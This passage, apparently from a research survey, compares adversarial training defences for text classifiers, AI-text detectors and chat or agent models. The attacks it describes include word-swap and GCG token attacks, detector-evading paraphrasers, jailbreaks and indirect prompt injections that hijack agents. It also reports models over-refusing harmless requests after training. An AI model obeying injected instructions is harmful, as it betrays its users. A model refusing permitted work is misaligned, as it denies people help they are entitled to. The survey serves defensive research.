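| Training | News: TextFooler | News: TextBugger | News: BERT-Attack | Reviews: TextFooler | Reviews: TextBugger | Reviews: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Retraining on word-substitution examples | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
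| PGD on word vectors | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB, a variant of PGD training | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++, with no limit on the shift | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

Retraining had an advantage, because the developer has to know the attack algorithm beforehand to make the training examples. It did better than ordinary PGD training on news but worse on reviews. FreeLB++ did better than retraining in five of the six columns, even though it wasn't trained on any word swaps. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text, from 94.5% to 95.1% on news and from 92.1% to 93.2% on reviews.

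The usual limit on the shift was too small. When Li, Xu and colleagues raised PGD's limit from 0.01 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler on news rose from 21.8% to 45.2%. Removing the limit made no further difference, because *t* steps of size α can move the vectors by at most *t*α, so the number of steps then determines how far the search can go. Robustness peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, and fell with more steps, perhaps because the shifted vectors no longer resembled the original text.

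Some of the other defences in the comparison train on a list of synonyms, and they did better when the attacker used the same list. Three of them had 39.0% to 46.6% accuracy under TextFooler on news when they trained on the attacker's list, but 28.2% to 31.8% when they trained on a different list that overlapped with it a lot. Android malware detectors were similarly vulnerable to attackers who used edits missing from the defender's list.

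One of the three, SAFER, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted each copy's answer as a vote. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attack getting less feedback. With voting, the output hardly changes until the attack is close to success, so an attack that follows the score stops early. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, and an attack designed for label-only access might do much better.

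### Stored examples and rerun attacks

Some evaluations in text research also reuse adversarial examples made for an older model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that this can be misleading, using models with no defence. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 3.5%. The researchers then retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new model correctly classified 76.6% of the adversarial examples made for the first model, but its accuracy fell to 1.6% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

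A defence can therefore appear to work on stored examples just because the model has changed. Si and colleagues report that models retrained on adversarial examples did well on the stored set but poorly when the attack ran again. The next table shows accuracy under rerun attacks for RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. SST-2 is a set of short film-review sentences, and PWWS is another word-swapping attack. Each model trained on adversarial examples was tested against the attack that had produced them.

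| Training | SST-2: PWWS | SST-2: TextFooler | IMDB: PWWS | IMDB: TextFooler | AG News: PWWS | AG News: TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28.4% | 5.4% | 28.1% | 6.4% | 47.5% | 25.5% |
| Retraining on adversarial examples | 25.3% | 9.7% | 24.8% | 12.5% | 67.0% | 44.6% |
| Mixing only | 30.0% | 11.0% | 44.1% | 21.1% | 45.7% | 26.6% |
| Retraining and mixing | 36.7% | 13.8% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 69.7% | 56.3% |

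Retraining alone helped substantially on news but did little on film reviews, where it made the model slightly less robust to PWWS. Mixing blends the internal vectors of two training texts and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a blend that is 70% a positive review and 30% a negative one gets a label that is 70% positive. This fills in some of the space between the discrete examples. Retraining and mixing together did best on every test in the table.

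The attacks changed a lot of text, which makes some results hard to interpret. To attack the combined defence on IMDB, PWWS replaced an average of 59.7% of the words. A review with that many substitutions may no longer express its original opinion, so some of the classifier's apparent failures could be correct answers. Li, Xu and colleagues set a limit of 10% on IMDB, which makes this problem less likely in their results.

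### Larger classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger classifiers generalise better. The 2025 version of the study adversarially trained classifiers built from two families of language models: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion. The tasks included recognising spam and judging which of two conversations with an AI assistant was more harmless.

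Their main training attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a text. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for these tokens and then tests them on the classifier, so it searches with gradients but always produces real tokens. Training ran in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts using the current classifier's gradients, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from the pool and the clean data, favouring adversarial examples that are recent or that the classifier gets badly wrong.
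3. Train on these texts and start the next round with a slightly longer attack.

The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep the amount of computation similar. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Effect of model size |
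|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, which uses no gradients | Robustness carried over at every size, with no advantage for larger models |
| Random tokens | GCG | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or not at all |
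| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size reliably resisted the attack |

In these tests, changing the attacker's search method mattered less than changing where it could insert tokens. But BEAST was weaker than GCG, so resisting it is only modest evidence of generalisation. Training on random tokens lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, which still leaves them easy to fool. The test with tokens inserted at the start used only one random seed because it took a lot of compute.

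Size also did not help equally on every task. When the attack moved to 90% of the way through the text, the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its robustness on spam but not on the harmlessness task. The harmlessness task is the closest of these tasks to content moderation, and it was hard even without an attack, with the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models choosing correctly only 66.8% and 71.0% of the time. It compares pairs of conversations, so its results may not apply to a filter that judges whether a single message breaks a rule.

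Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At a fixed model size, when the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own. Attackers did even better when they used a method or an insertion point absent from training. As models grew, attackers needed more computation relative to defenders, so defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

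### A detector that trains against a paraphraser

Detectors of AI-written text must handle paraphrasing, which can change almost every word. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which detectors with no special defence lost about 12 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on AI text after routine translation, summarising or paraphrasing.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other. The paraphraser is a language model that rewrites AI text, and its reward is the probability *D* that the detector assigns to the result being human. A bonus for varied output discourages it from settling on one style. The detector then trains to minimise

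$$-\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_h)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(x_m))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(G(x_m)))]$$

where *x_h* is human text, *x_m* is AI text and *G*(*x_m*) is the paraphrased version. There are two AI texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance them. The paraphraser is an attack policy that the training program updates repeatedly alongside the detector.

Hu and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human-written one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over text from eight language models and four collections of writing.

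| Detector | Original AI text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

RADAR was never trained on paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo, yet it detected them as well as it detected the original AI text. Its AUROC was also about 0.9 on paraphrases by Dipper, another paraphraser absent from training. It did better on its own paraphraser's output than on the original AI text, perhaps because it had learned to detect traces of that paraphraser.

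Some of RADAR's results were well below its averages. On essays by non-native English writers, its AUROC after GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the AI text ranged from 0.918 for one language model's output to 0.584 for another's. The test also did not include a newly trained attacker, since none of the three paraphrasers was trained further against the finished detector. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that rewriting guided by a detector's feedback substantially reduced RADAR's ability to detect AI text.

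### Attacks other than paraphrasing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, compared RADAR with several other defences under a much wider range of attacks. In their own system, GREATER, the attacker uses gradients from a surrogate model to shift the vectors of important words, finds real words that fit the shifted vectors, and tests the swaps on the detector. The attacker and the detector both update at every training step.

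The table gives attack success rates. The last column averages over all the attacks in the study, including several that are not shown.

| Training | Paraphrasing | Mixed edits | Typos | TextFooler | GREATER's attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.6% | 34.7% | 60.1% | 72.3% | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| Edited texts added once | 54.7% | 4.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 87.1% | 37.5% |
| Paraphrased texts added once | 6.3% | 32.3% | 59.7% | 70.0% | 84.3% | 35.9% |
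| Gradient-based shifts of word vectors (VAT) | 68.0% | 33.2% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 89.3% | 42.9% |
| RADAR | 2.1% | 18.8% | 41.5% | 14.5% | 71.0% | 18.6% |
| GREATER | 3.5% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 46.1% | 5.5% |

Adding edited or paraphrased texts to the training data a single time protected well only against similar changes. RADAR's training generalised well to TextFooler but less well to typos. A new run of the attack used to train GREATER still succeeded on nearly half of the texts, though GREATER resisted each of the other attacks in the study at least 91% of the time.

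Constant updating may explain part of GREATER's lead, but the strength of the training attack also mattered. When Li, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker query the detector more often during training, the success rate of paraphrasing fell from 10.8% to 3.5%. That rate also depended on the detector model, ranging from 1.7% to 43.4% across seven other models trained with GREATER.

The poor results for vector training conflict with the 2021 comparison. In that study, a version called TA-VAT raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler from 10.3% to 28.2%, but Li, Zhang and colleagues found that it raised TextFooler's success rate on their detector from 72.3% to 94.0%. The studies used different tasks, models and limits on the attacks, any of which could explain the conflict. The newer study did not test FreeLB++, the most successful vector method in the 2021 comparison.

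These defences can fail when the training set is small. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained detectors on 32 to 256 examples. When trained on 64 examples from the RAID benchmark, RADAR and GREATER fell close to chance under an attack that rewrites AI text to sound human. RADAR was only 70% accurate even on unaltered text, so the attack was not the only cause of its errors.

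Duan and colleagues' own system, REACT, prompts a language model to rewrite AI text to sound human, using one very human-like text and one very machine-like text as examples. As the detector trains, REACT updates the surrogate that chooses these examples and adds the new rewrites to its collection. Four attacks succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less than against the best rival in each setting. The attack that defeated the older detectors also rewrites text to sound human, so REACT had trained against a similar strategy, though not necessarily the same tool.

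### When someone edits human writing

RADAR again resisted paraphrasing but performed poorly on ordinary AI text in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which tested nine detectors on eleven attacks from RAID. Paraphrasing lowered RADAR's AUROC only from 0.874 to 0.857. But with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unaltered human writing, RADAR detected just 24% of the original AI texts and 21% of the paraphrased ones. For eight of the nine detectors, which language model wrote the text affected performance more than any attack did.

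Simple character edits did far more damage than paraphrasing. Cleaning the text before classification could undo two of the three worst attacks, but not the third, word substitution.

Most tests alter only the AI texts, so a detector can get a good score by treating any altered text as AI-written. When *Attacking Only Half the Data* applied the same attacks to human writing, detectors wrongly flagged up to 98% of it at thresholds meant to flag 1%.

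Adversarial training could encourage this mistake. RADAR's detector trains on paraphrased AI text but only on unaltered human text, so it can tell many of its training examples apart by signs of paraphrasing alone. REACT also rewrites human texts during training, but labels the results as AI-written. That label is defensible when a language model has rewritten the whole passage, but it would be wrong for human text with a few typos or swapped words. Developers who train on such edits could apply them to human texts too and keep the human label.

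## Which defence generalises for language models and the agents built on them?

Both defences can make a language model resist attacks that were not in its training. In a direct comparison, gradient-based training stopped more attacks than training against a learned attacker, but it made the models refuse far more harmless requests. For agents, which act through tools such as email and web search, most of the recent evidence comes from studies that use learned attackers.

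### Judging an attack when the output is text

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so an attack either changes the label or fails. But a chatbot can answer a request in countless ways, and an agent can do what its user asked while also doing something harmful.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A jailbreak tries to get a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection tries to get a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. Indirect injections are hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page.

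With jailbreaks, another language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful. The rewritten request must still ask for something harmful, just as an adversarial example must keep its true label. With agents, a program can often check what the agent did.

An evaluator needs to know both whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished its task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested an undefended agent on 949 attacked tasks from a benchmark called AgentLAB. The agent completed 564 of the tasks, but in 205 of those it also carried out the attacker's instruction. That leaves 359 safe completions, or 37.8%. In general,

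$$\text{safe completion rate} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{task}}\,(1 - I_{\text{attack}})\big]$$

where each *I* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, but its safe completion rate is also 0%.

Published defences for language models have often failed against attackers adapted to them.

### Shifting the model's internal vectors

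R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for chat models, trained on the output of GCG, the token search that Howe and colleagues also used on text classifiers. A single GCG attack can require hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoided this computation by using continuous adversarial training, which shifts the prompt's token vectors, as in gradient-based training of text classifiers.

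Let *x* be a harmful request, *y* a refusal and *ŷ* a harmful answer, and let *f*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model replies to *x* with *y*. The attack looks for the shift δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

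The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary conversations without an attack, because otherwise it can learn to refuse everything.

The attack took ten steps and could move each token's vector by 5% to 10% of the average vector length. Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the models on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, none of which was used in training. These attacks produce real text and can add to or rewrite the prompt, so their changes don't have to stay near the original vectors.

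Training made all five models substantially more robust, and the best results reached 100% robust accuracy. It also took 299 times less computation than R2D2. But each test used only 40 requests, and an attack that fails on 40 randomly chosen requests could still have a true success rate as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). The training and test requests also came from the same collection, HarmBench. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so these 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that robustness to shifted vectors can carry over to real text.

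*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the attack deeper into the model. It treats the model as two parts: *f*, which turns text into internal activations, and *g*, which turns those activations into a reply. PGD adds a change of limited size to the activations in between:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

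The attack changes the model's activations to make a known harmful reply more likely, and training favours a harmless reply to the same prompt. A separate set of harmless prompts helps keep the model useful. The changed activations, like shifted word vectors, may not match any real text.

*MixAT* (2025) combines shifted vectors with attacks made of real text. It reports that training on either kind alone limits generalisation, and that the text attacks in earlier work were limited and slow. The combined method was more robust than earlier ones across a wide range of attacks. This fits the earlier finding that retraining text classifiers on word swaps worked best when the training also blended their internal vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the vector approach theoretically and gives the same reason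 for using it, which is that searching for strong jailbreak prompts during training takes too much compute.

### One model playing both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers the new version as the defender without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model for both roles, so the attack policy changes throughout training.

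Half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look suspicious and earns a reward if the defender refuses them, so a defender that refuses everything does badly.

Liu and colleagues proved that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, every reply the defender gives is safe according to the judge. If some prompt still produced a harmful reply, the attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be in equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and attackers and defenders can cycle through strategies instead.

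They compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. The table averages their results over four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first three columns are attack success rates on benchmarks of stored jailbreaks. "Tricky" requests are harmless but phrased to look harmful. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

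| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Tricky harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.7% | 23.3% | 41.6% | 99.0% | 29.0% |
| Fixed prompts | 53.4% | 12.4% | 15.7% | 97.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-play | 31.0% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 92.4% | 18.4% |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary conversation | 49.6% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 97.7% | 28.9% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 40.4% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 96.3% | 28.9% |

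Self-play did better on all three benchmarks when neither method included ordinary conversation. Adding ordinary conversation restored the quality of the models' answers but removed most of self-play's advantage. The remaining advantage was mainly on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests used in training. The methods were about equal on the other two benchmarks.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of updating the attacker. The fixed prompts appear to have been plain requests, since only the versions with an active attacker rewrote requests. The advantage of self-play may therefore come from training on rewritten requests, even those from an attacker that never changes. Self-play also increased the number of training examples by 50%.

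Updating the defender made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Tava's single-run experiment had a similar result.

### Attackers that were not in self-play training

The stored jailbreaks don't adapt to the model under test, so Liu and colleagues also ran three attacks that search for new prompts against each model. PAIR and AutoDAN use a single prompt, while X-Teaming uses several turns of conversation.

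| Model | PAIR before | PAIR after | AutoDAN before | AutoDAN after | X-Teaming before | X-Teaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 76% | 66% |

Self-play reduced the success of every attack, so some robustness carried over to unseen methods, but X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. X-Teaming could use several turns, while the self-play attacker had only one, and it also used a different search method. The test did not include models trained on fixed prompts, so it doesn't show whether the improvement required a changing attacker.

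### Self-play against latent training

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play directly with latent adversarial training. The self-play models in the table also trained on ordinary conversation. The final column shows how often each model answered the harmless requests in XSTest, which were written to look unsafe.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
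|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No defence | 67.5% | 25.9% | 54.0% | 92.4% |
| | Self-play | 19.2% | 13.8% | 21.3% | 94.8% |
| | Latent training | 13.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | No defence | 86.4% | 27.8% | 39.0% | 94.8% |
| | Self-play | 48.4% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 96.4% |
| | Latent training | 22.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 55.2% |

Latent training stopped more attacks in every case. On Llama, this is weak evidence of robustness because the model refused almost every harmless request in XSTest. It wasn't refusing everything, since it answered 82.4% of the tricky harmless requests in WildJailbreak. The Qwen result is more informative because that model still answered more than half of the XSTest requests and resisted attacks much better than the self-play version.

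Gradient-based training may not inevitably cause these refusals. Liu and colleagues note that latent training is sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers to target, so different settings might have caused fewer refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that their vector-trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2, which was trained on real text. Earlier tests had missed R2D2's tendency to refuse harmless requests because they used the usual chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

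To compare the two defences fairly, an experimenter would tune both to refuse the same share of harmless requests, then test each against attackers it did not face in training. The comparison discussed here used only stored prompts as attacks.

### Frozen and trained attackers at OpenAI

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues group Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) with earlier work on automated attackers that either prompted existing models to attack or trained attackers for narrow goals in few settings.

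In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a defender against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model, the same kind of frozen model but able to test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Training against the attacker that learned alongside it produced the fastest improvement and the defender most robust to held-out direct prompt injections.

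The second attacker could fit each attack to the current defender, even though its parameters stayed the same. This makes the comparison more useful than one between a changing attacker and a stored set of prompts. Training the attacker's parameters evidently helped beyond what fitting each attack to the defender could achieve.

OpenAI's production training works more like policy-based retraining in rounds. Since GPT-5.2, the company has used successively stronger attackers to generate examples for each new model. For GPT-5.6, it trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area of use and all the data for coding agents.

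| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Between 50% and 89% of attacks resisted | Stronger examples or unfamiliar tasks |
| GPT-Red searching for new attacks | Under 4% succeeded | The attacks, but not the attack policy |
| Stored attacks written by people | All failed, after correction of one grading error | The source of the attacks |

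The test with GPT-Red is stronger than a replay of old prompts because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But it doesn't show what GPT-Red could do after more training against GPT-5.6. The human attackers wrote their attacks for older models, so they could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts at one type of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.1 had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker, but the models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

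### CoER and the value of good examples

Zhang and colleagues tested each stage of training separately on an agent built from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. CoER has three stages:

1. Train an attacker to imitate successful prompt injections written by stronger models.
2. Train the attacker and defender against each other with reinforcement learning, mixing in earlier versions of both.
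3. Have two stronger models, called teachers, carry out tasks while the trained attackers try to hijack them. Keep the runs in which a teacher finished safely, add some without an attack, and train the defender to imitate them.

The main tests covered seven areas, including banking, travel and shopping. The learned attacker in the table came from the second stage. Its parameters were the same against every defender, but it could revise later injections after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones. On AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each failed attack once. InjecAgent is a set of stored attacks, and the table shows results for its harder version. All figures are attack success rates except those in the third column, which are safe completion rates.

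| Training | Fixed templates | Learned attacker | Safe completion against learned attacker | GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| Fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Attacker and defender together | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| All three stages | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% |

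Training on fixed templates worked fairly well against those templates but only modestly against the learned attacker. Training the attacker and the agent together helped more. Neither method came close to the 0.2% that the agent reached after imitating the teachers.

The 0.2% attack success rate did not carry over to GPT-5.4, whose attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. Against GPT-5.4, the teachers' examples reduced attack success by only 1.7 percentage points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the second stage. Perhaps the examples taught the agent to resist the particular attackers present when the teachers produced them. On InjecAgent, by contrast, the examples helped a great deal, but its attacks cannot adapt.

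AgentLAB also shares some tasks and tools with CoER's training, although the attackers' goals were new. Neither external test includes results for the agent trained on fixed templates, so neither shows how much better joint training generalises.

### Separating the attacker from the teachers

To separate the effects of the second and third stages, Zhang and colleagues trained four agents on the same number of teacher examples. Two agents started from the original model and two from the jointly trained one. In each pair, one agent learned from teachers that had faced fixed templates, and the other from teachers that had faced the learned attackers. The table gives the learned attacker's success rate against each agent.

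| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed templates | Teachers faced learned attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Even the weakest combination did better than joint training without teachers, after which attacks still succeeded 25.8% of the time in the main tests. An agent could therefore gain more from imitating a stronger model under simple attacks than from reinforcement learning against a sophisticated attacker. One of the teachers was hijacked in only 0.4% of attacks. The learned attackers still helped, both when they attacked the agent during training and when they attacked the teachers.

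The choice of test attacker favours the right-hand column, because the teachers had faced attackers from the same training run. Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of tasks against the complete defence and 23.0% against the agent in the top left of the table.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished defender and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and then fell. Many studies omit this kind of test, but the attacker continued from an earlier version instead of starting from scratch, and it succeeded so rarely that it received almost no reward. As with malware policies, a failed search does not prove that the defence is robust, and GPT-5.4's 14.1% on different tasks suggests that some weaknesses remain.

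### Refused requests and unfinished tasks

Training against a learned attacker can also make a model much less useful. In self-play, Llama 3.1 answered only 52.8% of the tricky harmless requests when it could not reason privately before answering, compared with 85.2% when it could.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Lifelong Defender, a chat model trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence. Only 0.8% of prompt injections succeeded against one version, but that version completed 5.7% of tasks even without an attack. Lifelong Defender was trained on jailbreaks in conversation, where refusing is often right, and was built on a different model from CoER. Its low completion rate may reflect weak tool use as well as excessive refusal.

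CoER's reward discourages refusal. The defender gets 1 point for finishing the task safely, loses 0.2 if it fails without being hijacked, and loses 1 if the attack succeeds. When there was no attack, the trained agent completed 80.5% of tasks on average, up from 77.9% before training.

The agent got worse at some tasks, which the average does not show. In a separate set of tests, it completed 11 of 16 banking tasks when not attacked, down from 15 before training, while its score on shopping tasks rose from 7 to 12 out of 20. On travel tasks under attack, imitating the teachers lowered safe completion from 82.1% to 67.1%, even though the attack success rate stayed at 2.9%.

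## Does training against more attackers, or for more rounds, close the gap?

Training against more attackers, or for more rounds, usually makes new attacks less successful or harder to find, but neither has closed the gap. After nine rounds of retraining, a superhuman Go program still lost 42% of its games against a newly trained opponent. Adding more kinds of attack can also create a conflict, because the features that resist one kind may be the easiest for another to change.

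### Average or worst case

Suppose a developer knows *n* attacks, *A*₁ to *Aₙ*, each with its own set of permitted changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train on all of them:

$$\text{average:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i)$$

$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{k}\; L(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i)$$

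Here *A*ₖ(*xᵢ*) is attack *k*'s version of training input *i*. The first method trains on every version, while the second trains only on the version with the highest loss, which may come from a different attack for each input. Both methods run every attack on every input, so each extra attack slows training.

The worst-case method suits defending against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 20% of inputs, so the average error is 20%. An attacker who can use either one succeeds on 20% of inputs if both attacks work on the same inputs, but on 40% if they work on entirely different ones. The average can also hide a high error rate on one attack, since rates of 5% and 45% have the same average as two rates of 25%. Tramèr and Boneh therefore consider the worst case the better measure for security.

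### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist two particular attacks at once. In one example that fits their proof, each input has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 features are weak, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The first attacker can change every feature by 0.04. The second can divide a total change of 2 among the features in any way.

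| Classifier | No attack | Small change to every feature | Changes totalling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The first attacker's change of 0.04 cannot reverse the strong feature, but the second attacker can use its whole budget on that feature and turn +1 into −1. For a positive input, the weak features add up to 200 on average. The first attacker can lower this sum by 400, while the second can lower it by only 2.

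Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real data are more complicated, so the proof shows that such conflicts can occur but not how common they are.

The conflict was milder on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs. Networks trained on the worst of several attacks usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each attack separately. The exception was an MNIST network trained against attacks that limit the size of a change in three different ways. It seemed robust to gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. Gradient masking was part of the cause, and this time it appeared even though the training attacks took many steps.

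The true loss of accuracy may be larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes a competing method, notes that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points. Restarts might have lowered some of their accuracy figures.

A classifier that resists every attack on the list may still fail when an attacker combines them, for instance by using half of the permitted pixel noise and half of the permitted rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for linear classifiers in a model like the one above, mixing noise and rotation can do more damage than either alone. Mixing two kinds of pixel limit gave the attacker no such advantage against linear classifiers, and the CIFAR10 networks behaved the same way.

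### Adding an attack to a trained model

Developers often learn of an attack only after they have trained a model. If they then train on the new attack alone, they may undo the earlier defence, as happened in Hamm and Mehra's FGSM rounds. Training on all the old attacks as well avoids this, but takes more computation with each attack added.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses this problem with continual robust training, in which the developer keeps training the existing model as new attacks appear. Regularisation, an extra term in the training loss, is meant to preserve robustness to earlier attacks. However, a model that still resists ten known attacks may fail against an eleventh, so preserving robustness to old attacks does not by itself protect against new ones.

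### Opponents that learn to beat one agent

Game-playing agents offer unusually clear tests against new attackers. They choose moves instead of assigning labels as classifiers do, and an attack succeeds when the agent loses the game. The attacker is an opponent who can influence what the agent sees only by making legal moves. The developer knows the rules of the game, so an incomplete list of permitted changes, the biggest weakness in the Android tests, cannot explain a failure.

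In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control simulated robots. The agents had learned through self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers kept each agent fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The newly trained blocker won 86% of games against the runner, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, even though it only lay on the ground in contorted positions that led the runner to make bad moves. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1%, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not defeat the runner.

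Gleave and colleagues then retrained agents against the opponents that had beaten them. This protected each agent against that particular opponent, but the same attack method found a new opponent that could beat the retrained agent in a different way, by physically interfering with it. Gleave and colleagues saw this as a sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of opponents.

### A population of opponents

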